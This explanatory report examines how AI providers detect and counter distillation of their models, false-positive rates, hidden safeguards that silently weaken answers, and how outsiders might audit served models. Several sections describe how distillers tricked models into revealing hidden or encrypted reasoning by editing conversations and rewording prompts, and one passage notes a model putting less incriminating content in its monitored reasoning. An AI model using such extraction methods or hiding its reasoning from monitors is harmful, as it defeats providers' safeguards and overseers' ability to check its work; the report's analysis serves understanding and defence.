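# Distillation detection as a pretext for weakening AI models, and how to audit for unannounced degradation

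## What a served model is, and what counts as unannounced degradation

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what should come next. Companies such as Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini) run the strongest models and sell access to them. Customers send text in and get text back, but they do not get a copy of the model. A company that sells access this way is the *provider*.

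Some customers collect a model's answers and train their own models on them. Training one model on another's outputs is called *distillation*. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers to build rival models this way, and they monitor for it. When they think they have detected it, they can close the account, refuse the request, or give a weaker answer than the model's best, and the customer may be unable to tell. This raises the suspicion that a provider could cite distillation as its reason for weakening a model and apply the measure to people who weren't distilling. How far a provider could do this depends on what it can change while keeping the model's name the same, and it can change nearly everything.

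### One request, from question to answer

When a developer asks Claude why a billing script charges some customers twice, the question reaches the provider through an API (application programming interface), the channel by which one company's software calls another's. The request also includes the name of the model the developer wants and perhaps some settings, such as how much effort to spend on reasoning. The answer comes from the *served model*, which consists of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the instructions, settings, routing and filters around them.

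If the developer is working in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the software adds a system prompt before the question. This is a set of standing instructions that most users never read, and small edits to it matter. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line asking for final responses of at most 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Two models then did 3% worse on one test in a broader set, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Developers who called the API directly never had the line.

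Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, then check requests for signs of misuse. If one of them flags the billing question, the model that the developer named may never receive it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it arranged for a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer flagged requests instead, a substitution called a *fallback*. The fallback happens automatically in the apps. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for Fable 5, the API blocks flagged requests and returns a reason by default, but developers can opt in to the fallback.

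A request that passes the filters goes to a router, which picks the machines that will process it. In August 2025, Anthropic's router began sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs, without any change to the model's weights or name. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, and that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

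The system first uses the weights at this step. The model handles text as *tokens*, each about the size of a word or part of a word, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. A sampling rule discards the least likely tokens, then picks one of the rest at random, in proportion to their probabilities. Anthropic's rule typically keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 0.99 or 0.999. The process repeats for each new token. Because the choice is random, the same question can get a good answer and a poor one within a minute, with no change anywhere in the system. But this step can also go wrong. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, each with its own software, and in the same summer of 2025 a compiler fault on one of them sometimes excluded the most probable token from the selection.

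Many models also write a *reasoning trace*, the text in which they work towards an answer. The developer with the billing problem will not see the original trace. According to Anthropic's documentation, the visible text is only a summary, some settings omit even that, and the full reasoning comes back to the customer encrypted. If the model reasoned less carefully about the script than it would have last week, the developer has little besides the final answer to judge by.

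Some services offer a closer view by returning *log probabilities*, which reveal small shifts in a model well before its prose does. A log probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token. A value of 0 means certainty, and lower values mean less likely tokens. In an example from OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a model classified a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra. It gave "Art" a log probability of −0.028, or about 97%, and "Sports" −4.278, or about 1.4%. If the probability of "Art" later fell to 90%, the model would still answer "Art" nine times in ten and a casual user would notice nothing, but the log probability would have moved from −0.028 to −0.105.

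### Names that stay fixed and names that move

Providers do make promises about model names. A *snapshot* is a version of a model that is meant to stay fixed under its name, which traditionally includes a date. An *alias* is a name that the provider may point at a newer version. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the alias "chat-latest" moved to a new snapshot on May 28, June 24 and August 6, 2026, and OpenAI recommends other models for products that customers depend on. Anthropic similarly advises using the dated name in production software, because its aliases typically move within a week of a new release.

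A model's name does not always show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias, while "claude-sonnet-4-6", which has the same format, is a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its names between the two. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic explains this rule and promises that the weights behind a snapshot never change. It also states that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can all change under a fixed name, with effects it describes as occasional and minor. The routing fault of 2025 was neither minor nor brief for the users it affected, so a fixed name is good evidence that the weights are unchanged but rather weak evidence that the answers are.

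One set of weights can also have more than one name. Fable 5 shares its weights with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners. Fable 5 has extra safeguards, some of which are lifted in Mythos 5. On cybersecurity tasks, which trigger the safeguards, Fable 5 performs about as well as the older Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 scores far higher. The gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 comes entirely from the systems around the weights.

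### Distillation, with and without permission

To distil a model, a developer sends it a large number of prompts, saves the answers, and trains a second model to produce similar ones. The stronger model can also grade the second model's attempts during training. Distillation is not disreputable in itself, and providers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. For example, OpenAI's changelog describes GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini, a voice model from July 2026, as a distilled model.

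Providers object to competitors distilling their models without permission, partly for commercial reasons. The competitor quickly acquires, at a fraction of the cost, abilities that the provider paid to develop. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reported that OpenAI, in a February 2026 memo to US lawmakers, accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on its work, though it accepted that distillation also has legitimate uses. Another reason is safety. A copied model may pick up the original's skill at, say, finding software vulnerabilities without its refusals to help attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) adds a geopolitical argument, that distillation lets Chinese laboratories get around the effect of American export controls on advanced chips. The safety and geopolitical arguments appeal to the public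 interest rather than the company's own, but all three reasons support the same measures, so it is hard to tell from a measure alone which reason lies behind it.

In its February 23, 2026 post, Anthropic also made the most detailed accusation up to then, alleging that three Chinese laboratories had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other data attached to the requests, but the post does not include the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. TechRadar reported that the Chinese Embassy in Washington has denied such accusations. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026)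 reports that three US security agencies named six firms in September 2026, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had accused.

The totals are large, but they average only about 700 exchanges per account, and a busy developer debugging a billing script could plausibly send as many. A provider therefore has to look for patterns across accounts, which can produce *false positives*, meaning innocent requests or accounts that the system flags.

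### Disclosed or not, general or targeted

*Unannounced degradation* is a fall in the quality of a served model that the provider has not disclosed to those affected. The definition does not require intent, because a bug the provider has not found still makes customers' answers worse. Degradation is *targeted* if it affects only certain users, accounts or kinds of request, and *general* otherwise. Each cell of the table holds a real example from Anthropic, which has published unusually full accounts of such changes.

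| | General | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed to those affected** | In March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium and explained why in a notice inside the product. | Fable 5's classifiers hand flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic tells the user. |
| **Not disclosed to those affected** | From March 26 to April 10, 2026 a bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in Claude Code sessions that had once sat idle for over an hour. Anthropic explained it afterwards. | At its launch on June 9, 2026, Fable 5 gave weakened answers to requests about building frontier AI models, with no notice to the user. Anthropic changed this within days. |

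Only the bottom row is unannounced degradation, and the suspicion about distillation defences concerns the right-hand half of it.

Degradation is general if it doesn't select people by who they are or what they ask about, even if it doesn't affect everyone. The idle-session bug was general in this sense, although it missed anyone who worked without long breaks. An affected user may be unable to tell general degradation from the targeted kind. Anthropic's routing in 2025 was "sticky", meaning that a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. That user would have had bad answers repeatedly while colleagues had good ones, and could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the company had singled them out.

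Not every change makes a model worse. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster by reworking its serving software, without changing the weights. In March it fixed a small bug in how GPT-5.4 handled images and told customers that some results might improve. A customer could have detected both changes but would have had no grounds for complaint. Lower reasoning effort is harder to classify. Anthropic's tests found that it made answers slightly less capable and waits much shorter. The company considered this a good trade-off until users disagreed, and on April 7 it reversed its decision to lower the effort. Anyone who alleges degradation therefore has to specify the measure on which quality fell.

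It can be unclear whether a safeguard counts as disclosed, as with the hidden one in Fable 5. Anthropic's launch post listed three kinds of request that would trigger a fallback and promised to inform users each time. It did not mention a fourth safeguard, as *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, pointed out. Section 1.5 of the 319-page system card did describe it. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), quotes the card's statement that safeguards for requests aimed at frontier AI development "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers and developers began objecting within hours of the release. The revised system card of June 11 describes an ordinary fallback in place of the hidden safeguard.

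Anthropic disclosed the safeguard's existence, purpose and expected reach in the system card, which is how the critics knew of it. A company bent on concealment would have left that out. But users who received a weakened answer could not learn from the card that the safeguard had been applied to their request. Since the definition depends on notice to those affected, a restriction like this one counts as unannounced. The term for it is a *hidden safeguard*, meaning one that changes the answer without telling the user.

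### Two meanings of pretext

People who call distillation a pretext can mean either of two things. They may mean that the stated reason is false. For example, a provider short of computing power might move its heaviest users to a cheaper model and, when they complain, tell them their traffic looked like distillation. To establish this, a critic needs evidence of motive, either internal messages or a pattern the stated reason can't explain, such as restrictions that tighten when the servers are full and relax when they are not. Poor answers alone are not enough, because a sincere provider with a bad detector would also produce them.

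Or they may mean that the reason is real but the measure covers much more than it justifies. Motive hardly matters to this claim. The relevant evidence is about scope: how many innocent people the measure catches, how much they lose, and whether something narrower would have worked. Fable 5's biology safeguard shows what such evidence can look like, although the reason for it was weapons rather than distillation. Anthropic wrote at launch that the model would fall back on most requests related to biology and chemistry, and that it had accepted "overly broad safeguards" in order to release the model sooner. Someone can accept that the company fears bioweapons and still ask whether covering most of biology was too much. Outsiders can partly answer that question by sending harmless biology questions and counting the fallback notices, which a hidden safeguard would not produce.

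## How providers detect distillation, and how often they flag the wrong people

How many innocent people a distillation defence catches depends on how well the provider can recognise distillation, which it can't observe directly. Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers to train an AI model on Claude's answers without permission, as KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026) explains, but the training happens later, on the customer's own computers. According to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, intent separates an attack from ordinary distillation. The provider can't observe intent either, so it has to guess from the requests it receives and the accounts that send them.

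### What a single request can show

An attempt to draw out the model's reasoning is the easiest thing to catch in a single request. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the AI companies' industry body, describes reasoning traces as a prime target because they can train another model to reason in the same way. Anthropic found that a model trained on the full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained on summaries of the traces scored 71.8%, according to 许 (2026), *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report for a Chinese financial news site. Hiding the traces makes them harder to collect but doesn't end the attempts. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of tricking its models into revealing hidden traces, and Google probably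 stopped showing Gemini's because it feared distillation.

Anthropic has a classifier for such requests. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists common triggers, including a "scratchpad" section that the model must fill in before it answers and a field named "reasoning" in structured output. The wording can be in a system prompt or the description of a software tool, which the user may never see. 许 reports that the system has also blocked people who asked Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language or to write it between particular tags.

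Honest developers write such prompts too. A company that uses Claude to suggest refunds might add a "reasoning" field so that its staff can see why the model suggested each one. The provider would be wrong to conclude that the company is distilling, even though the classifier correctly detected a request for reasoning.

A second check looks for edited conversations. The customer's software sends Claude's encrypted reasoning back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. Distillers found that they could get Claude to decrypt and print this reasoning by editing the earlier part of the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now compares the conversation with the one that produced the reasoning and returns an error if they differ. The check detects edits reliably but can't tell why they were made. Many programs edit earlier turns for ordinary reasons,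 most often to shorten a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2, but on several other models it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026, because Anthropic sees the most abuse among new accounts. On those models, an honest new customer can get an error for an edit that an older customer can make freely.

### What takes many requests

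Most distillation prompts look like ordinary work and don't ask for hidden reasoning. Anthropic published an approximation of one it had seen repeatedly. It begins "You are an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge" and asks for insights based on real data, supported by complete and transparent reasoning. Any company analysing sales figures might write this prompt. It becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

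The provider looks at volume, repetition and subject matter over time. Some subjects suggest distillation more strongly than others. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which is useful for training a model that needs an automatic judge. Timing can also help. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

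A provider can see these patterns only if it knows which accounts belong together, and distillers spread their requests across accounts to prevent that. Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts through shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. A shared payment method is fairly strong evidence, stronger than a shared network address, because unrelated customers rarely have one in common. Chinese laboratories often buy access through resellers, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing distillation with requests from unrelated customers. Someone who bought access from that reseller to write essays would look to Anthropic like part of the campaign.

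NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), the advisory behind the September accusations against six firms, also recommends that providers watch for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that immediately use the maximum, and traffic on the scale of a large enterprise. These signals are easy to measure but not very specific. A start-up that moves a working product to a new account could reach its limits on the first morning. The agencies also describe distillers whose software automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one, but many ordinary companies have software that does the same during an outage.

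### The two-stage classifier and its error rate

Anthropic's fullest account of these defences, *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026), cites early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. One of the methods is a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. 许 reports that it runs on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and that its false-positive rate is below 0.1%.

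Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains the reason for having two stages, although it concerns a different classifier, which stops people from talking Claude into harmful answers. A small, cheap model screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate model, which decides. The first stage can afford to be wrong fairly often, because its mistakes cost computing time and don't lead straight to a refusal. If the distillation classifier works the same way, a first stage that wrongly suspected 2% of innocent requests and a second that wrongly confirmed 4% of those would together flag 0.08%. (These percentages are invented.)

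A false-positive rate is the number of innocent items flagged, divided by the number of all innocent items. 许's report doesn't specify whether the items are requests, accounts or sessions, which makes a big difference. It probably means requests, since the classifier refuses individual requests. A programming session can easily involve 200 requests. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one in the session would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. If the items were sessions, that chance would be 0.1%.

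The errors are unlikely to be independent, though. A program that sends the same "reasoning" field with every request will probably have nearly all of its requests flagged or nearly none. The same 0.1% could therefore mean that every customer is occasionally interrupted, or that one customer in a thousand can hardly use the model, assuming all customers send the same number of requests.

The rate also depends on what Anthropic counts as innocent. Its documentation warns that harmless work can trigger the classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, competing AI models and general harms. It gives no such warning for reasoning extraction, which it defines by what the request asks for. By that definition, flagging the refund company's request would be correct. If Anthropic measures the rate this way, it could be well below 0.1% even though many of the people flagged have never trained a model.

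The figure is Anthropic's own, and no outside body appears to have published a check of it. An outsider could send harmless requests and count the refusals. About 3,000 in a row without a refusal would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate for that kind of request was below 0.1%. But the overall rate depends on the mix of requests that real customers send, which only Anthropic has. Anthropic charges for requests refused before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives, and cybersecurity isn't among them. This suggests that it tracks the errors and that some of its classifiers do worse than the one for reasoning.

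Much less is public about how well other providers detect distillation. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) drew on accounts from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and described the leading companies' efforts to detect misuse as improving but of "mixed success". The companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access. Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have published an error rate to compare with Anthropic's.

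### Why an accurate detector can still be wrong about most of its flags

The share of flags that are right depends on how common distillation is, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% does not mean that 99.9% of flags are right. The table shows two cases with invented numbers. In both, the provider receives 10 million requests, and its detector flags 90% of distillation requests and 0.1% of innocent ones.

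| | Distillation is 0.2% of requests | Distillation is 0.02% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation requests | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Caught (90%) | 18,000 | 1,800 |
| Innocent requests | 9,980,000 | 9,998,000 |
| Wrongly flagged (0.1%) | 9,980 | 9,998 |
| Share of flags that are right | 64% | 15% |

The detector is identical in both columns. When distillation is ten times rarer, the number of correct flags falls by 90%, while the number of wrong flags barely changes. For 90% of its flags to be correct in the second case, the provider could make only 200 wrong ones, a false-positive rate of 0.002%.

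Nobody outside the companies knows what share of usage is distillation, and that share can change. If the defences work and distillers give up or move to another provider, the share falls, and a larger proportion of the remaining flags are of innocent people. A provider could honestly report the same low error rate throughout.

Evidence about accounts can make up for this. Suppose that a distillation request is 50 times as likely as an innocent one to come from an account that shares a payment card with a banned account. In the second column, the odds that a flag is right are 1,800 to 9,998, or about 0.18 to 1. If the flagged request comes from an account with such a card, the odds are 50 times higher, about 9 to 1, so the flag is right about 90% of the time. This calculation assumes that the card and the wording of the request are independent evidence. Ten flags on one account can't be combined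 this way if the requests all came from the same template, because the classifier may have made the same mistake ten times.

A provider therefore has reason to ask for more evidence before closing an account than before refusing a request. A customer whose request is wrongly refused may have to rewrite it, while a closed account can stop a business. But a slow decision gives a distiller more time to collect the model's outputs. 许 reports that Anthropic closed some accounts within two hours of the start of an attack, which leaves little time for a person to examine the evidence.

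### Honest users who look like distillers

Bulk data processing produces nearly every pattern that Anthropic describes. An insurer that uses Claude to sort 50,000 claim letters sends the same instructions 50,000 times, on one narrow subject, possibly through several accounts. A good detector might distinguish this from distillation because the letters are real documents that arrive as customers write them, whereas a distiller's prompts tend to cover an ability systematically. But if the insurer is clearing a backlog, its traffic comes in one burst.

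Synthetic data is harder still to judge. Companies ask models to invent customer conversations or faulty records, often to test their own software. Their requests resemble a distiller's because both need thousands of varied, realistic examples. Some companies then train a small internal model on the results, perhaps to sort their email. Doing this without permission breaks the usage policy as KIberblick describes it, even though they aren't building a rival to Claude. Flagging them would be correct under the rules, but it would still surprise them.

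Even a single request from academics who study how models reason can look like distillation, because they may ask for the model's full reasoning. They may also need that reasoning for many versions of the same problem. Their accounts may attract extra suspicion too. Anthropic says fraudsters most commonly exploit educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up programmes, and it has tightened verification for all three.

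People who run benchmarks send large sets of difficult tasks in bursts, repeat them with small changes, and start again as soon as a new model appears, much as MiniMax did. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that distillers also run quality tests to find out whether a provider is taking countermeasures against them, so an auditor who looks for hidden degradation does something distillers also do.

Running benchmarks may have prompted the one recent accusation that an apparently innocent customer has made public. On November 24, 2026, a user of the forum Hacker News wrote that Anthropic had accused their company of distilling Claude and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The user said the company trained no models, and suspected that its automated regression tests had triggered the accusation. These tests run a set of benchmark tasks whenever the company changes its AI settings. KIberblick points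 out that none of this is proven. The user was anonymous, didn't publish Anthropic's message and didn't return to the discussion, and Anthropic had not commented by November 26. If the story is true, the company could show Anthropic its test code and explain the timing of its requests, but it had no obvious way to prove that it had not trained a model somewhere else.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and received 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000 succeeded, according to 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026). These figures cover bans for every reason, with no separate count for distillation. The Chinese technology outlet takes the success rate of about 11% as a sign that appealing is almost useless, but it could equally mean that most of those who appealed had broken the rules. Appeals amounted to only about 3.5% of bans. Operators of fake accounts have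 little reason to appeal, but some honest users probably didn't appeal either, so the 42,000 reversals are closer to a minimum for wrongful bans than an estimate of them.

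## What providers do to flagged requests

Other measures against suspected distillers are harder to notice than a ban, and customers can't appeal against a measure they don't notice. The table lists the main ones from most to least visible. It mostly follows Anthropic's practice, because Anthropic has published the most detail.

| Response | What the user sees | What an innocent user can lose | Appeal |
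|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer, and a reason | The answer, and sometimes the price of the request | Feedback button, or support |
| Account ban | A closed account | All access | Appeal to the provider |
| Tighter limits | A usage limit that arrives sooner | Volume of work | General support |
| Fallback | A notice naming the weaker model | Quality, often for the rest of the conversation | Feedback button, or switching back |
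| Summarised reasoning | A summary, or nothing | The detail needed to check the work | None, because it applies to everyone |
| Checks on returned reasoning | An error, or an entry in a technical field | The model's earlier reasoning, and extra tokens | None; the developer has to change the software |
| Altered output | Nothing | Accuracy or clarity, by an unknown amount | None, because the user doesn't know |

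Researchers have built and tested ways of altering output. No provider appears to have announced using any of the published methods on customers, but the other measures are all in use.

### Refusals, and who pays for them

When a classifier flags a request as an attempt to extract a Claude Fable model's reasoning, the user gets no answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, these requests no longer go to a weaker model, which is where requests flagged for distillation went when Fable 5 launched in June. The reason is probably security, because a weaker model given the same conversation might output reasoning that had been hidden in the stronger model's responses.

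The cause of a refusal can be hard to find. The classifiers check all of the model's input, including files, web pages and saved memory, so a sentence in a document the user never opened can trigger a refusal. The API returns a refusal with status code 200, which normally means success, and a field that gives the reason for stopping. A program that checks only for error codes may record the refusal as an empty answer.

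A developer whose request is wrongly flagged can usually do something about it. Anthropic suggests asking for a short explanation, or for the evidence behind a result, instead of the full reasoning. The company that uses Claude to suggest refunds could therefore replace its "reasoning" field with a two-sentence justification. If the new wording fails too, the developer can send the request ID to support. Security professionals can also apply to a verification programme for defensive work on Anthropic's Opus models, but Anthropic describes no equivalent for people who legitimately need full reasoning.

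许 reports that on September 24, 2026, Anthropic resumed charging for blocked requests, provided that the safeguard responsible has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. The charge applies to refusals for biology, frontier model development and distillation, even when the model has produced no output. It is meant to make repeated attempts expensive, since a distiller who tries thousands of wordings to find one that works now pays for the failures too.

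On average the charge should rarely fall on honest customers, but false flags tend to cluster. A company whose standard prompt triggers the classifier could pay for nearly every request and get nothing in return until somebody notices. If its software retries automatically, it pays for each retry too. Programming tools typically resend the whole conversation with each request, so a refusal late in a long session can be fairly expensive. According to 许, Anthropic has acknowledged that the charges affect some legitimate users. Anthropic credits part of the extra cost of a fallback but describes no refund for a mistaken refusal.

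OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the company trained the model to be more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk, and to refuse them a broader range of requests that could serve good or bad ends. This measure is aimed at dangerous uses, not distillation. A flagged user would see an ordinary refusal and could easily assume that everyone gets the same one. OpenAI doesn't say in the overview whether it tells users they have been flagged.

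### Bans and tighter limits

Anthropic has reportedly banned tens of thousands of accounts in connection with distillation. These are probably less than 1% of all its bans, so the overall success rate for appeals is very weak evidence of how often people accused of distillation win theirs.

On several recent models, including Fable 5.2, only the account that created encrypted reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse it. Anthropic introduced this rule partly to stop banned distillers from moving their collected transcripts to new accounts. An innocent customer who is banned and resumes a long project from an unlinked account also has to continue without Claude's earlier reasoning.

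Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning get stricter usage limits. This works against distillers because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, the abilities of a *student* model, which learns by copying a *teacher* model, depend partly on how many outputs its developer can collect. It also hurts honest customers with bulk work, such as the insurer clearing a backlog of claim letters. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how far the limits fall, how long they stay lower, or whether it tells customers why. Someone who reaches a limit sooner than usual might reasonably assume they had used the model more that week.

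### Fallback to a weaker model

Some requests close to distillation still lead to a fallback. For example, if a Fable user asks for help with infrastructure for training a large model across many machines, the classifier for frontier model development may pass the request to Claude Opus 5. The apps show a notice explaining the switch and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. This visible fallback replaced the hidden safeguard of June 2026 after the complaints described in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*.

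After a flagged request, the app stays on the Opus model for the rest of the conversation, so one false flag can lower the quality of every later answer. The user can switch back to Fable at any time, but the original message is still in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again. Editing that message often helps. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation and they decide what to do next.

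People who use Claude through another company's product have less protection. The API returns the reason for a block to the developer's software, and the developer decides whether to pass it on. Someone using a product advertised as running on Fable could get an Opus answer without being told, even though Anthropic had disclosed the switch to the developer.

### Summaries in place of reasoning

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all hide the reasoning trace from everyone, so this measure needs no detector and produces no false positives. Customers still pay for the hidden text. Anthropic bills reasoning tokens as output even when it doesn't return them, so customers can't check the charge against what the model wrote.

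The best public evidence that summarizing traces hinders copiers is Anthropic's experiment with Opus 4.8. The student model trained on full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The gap is 43 of the test's 500 tasks, which chance differences between tasks would rarely produce.

But the student trained on summaries still did well, and the published comparison has no score for the same student before it learned anything from Claude. Without that baseline, nobody can tell how much of the benefit the summaries withheld. If the untrained student would have scored 60%, for example, full traces added 20.4 points and summaries added 11.8, so summaries blocked about 42% of the gain. If it would have scored 70%, they blocked about 83%. (Both baselines are invented.)

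OpenAI found a difference in the same direction. Students trained on exact traces did better than those trained on high-level summaries, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). The students learned coding and defensive security, first by imitating examples and then through a little reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts. O'Shei gives no scores, so the size of OpenAI's effect can't be compared with Anthropic's.

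Hidden traces also limit the meaning of Anthropic's estimate that distillers now collect 90 to 99 percent less. The estimate refers to "the number of reasoning tokens extracted", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), so it would not include a distiller who gathers only final answers and the summaries that every customer can see.

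Hiding or summarizing a model's reasoning makes it harder for honest users to supervise the model. O'Shei argues that the reasoning often shows the first sign that an automated process is going wrong, and that without it a developer may not stop an agent before it does something destructive. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) similarly object in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* that brief summaries deprive users of information they need to follow and verify the work.

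This argument may be getting weaker as models improve. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its reasoning text and less likely to put incriminating information there, so a developer who could read all of it would still miss some problems. OpenAI still considers this text useful enough to monitor in its own work, and its customers have to rely on that monitoring for anything a summary leaves out.

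### Checks on reasoning that customers send back

Distillers have tricked OpenAI's models, as well as Claude, into revealing encrypted reasoning. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on September 30, 2026, describes operators who got the company's models to reproduce protected reasoning without breaking the encryption. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

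Anthropic calls its check for edited conversations *preserved thinking*. On affected accounts, the check can interrupt legitimate software. For example, a support assistant may get an error and stop while helping someone because it shortened a long conversation, inserted a reminder into an earlier turn, or gave Claude a new tool partway through.

Developers have two options. They can edit conversations with two of Anthropic's own features, both still in beta, one that summarises old messages and one that adds or removes tools without changing earlier turns. Or they can tell the API to discard any reasoning that fails the check and carry on. Claude then answers without that part of its earlier reasoning and may have to repeat it. Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase output tokens, and recommends it only as a stopgap. Users of Claude Code and Anthropic's apps don't have to change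 anything, so the burden falls on independent developers, some of whom compete with those products.

Other checks never cause an error. If the reasoning comes from an unlinked account, or from a model whose reasoning the current model can't read, the API drops it and continues. Switching accounts in the middle of a Claude Code session has the same effect. According to Anthropic's documentation, a field in the response lists what the API dropped, but the person using the finished product is unlikely to see it. They may notice only that an answer took longer and was perhaps less consistent with earlier ones.

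The rule tying encrypted reasoning to an account is meant to protect privacy as well as prevent distillation. The reasoning can contain private information that isn't visible in the transcript, and the rule keeps a leaked transcript from exposing it. Accounts within the same organisation are linked automatically, so colleagues can usually still share work.

OpenAI's version is less visible than Anthropic's default. If someone edits an earlier message, the API drops the reasoning that came after it, according to O'Shei's account of OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*. A developer with an honest reason to edit would get an answer instead of an error, so the product would keep running but the missing reasoning would be easier to overlook. OpenAI also scans the instructions its models send to outside tools for leaked reasoning.

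In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. But OpenAI's defences combine model training with filters and enforcement, so it is unclear from these figures how much dropping reasoning contributed to the improvement. The figures also count only successful attacks. Neither company appears to have published the number of honest conversations that lost reasoning.

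### Altering the text itself

All the measures described so far leave some sign, even if only an entry in a technical field. A provider could instead let the answer through but change its wording so that a model trained on it learns less. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was developing safeguards, some of them in the model itself, to make outputs less useful for distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". The same month, Google's threat intelligence group wrote that its real-time defences could degrade the performance of a student model. Neither company explained its method. Apart from the hidden safeguard on Fable 5 and decoy tools in Claude Code, most of what outsiders know about such techniques comes from published research.

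The best-known technique is *antidistillation sampling*, which Savani, Trockman and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper of that name. It changes the step at which the model picks its next token, by adding a second term to each token's score:

score = (log probability ÷ temperature) + (strength × estimated harm to a student)

The system converts the scores back into probabilities and picks a token. The temperature, an ordinary setting, controls how random the choice is. With the strength at 0, the model behaves normally. As the strength rises, the model increasingly favours tokens that would make a student model worse.

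The provider doesn't have the distiller's student, so it estimates the harm with a small stand-in model. Ideally, it would train the stand-in on one candidate token and measure how much the model's error on a set of test problems rises, but repeating this for every possible token would take far too long. The provider instead uses calculus to approximate the result. It copies the stand-in and changes the copy's weights slightly in the direction that increases its errors. If the altered copy assigns a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token would push a student in the same direction. The estimated harm is the difference between the token's two log probabilities, divided by the size of the weight change. This requires two extra runs of a small model for each token.

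Suppose that the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, with estimated harms of −1, 0 and 2, and that the temperature is 1. The third word's probability rises from 10% to 29% at a strength of 0.5, and to 59% at a strength of 1. Choosing that word makes almost no difference to the reader if the three are near-synonyms, but it makes a calculation wrong if the word is an incorrect digit.

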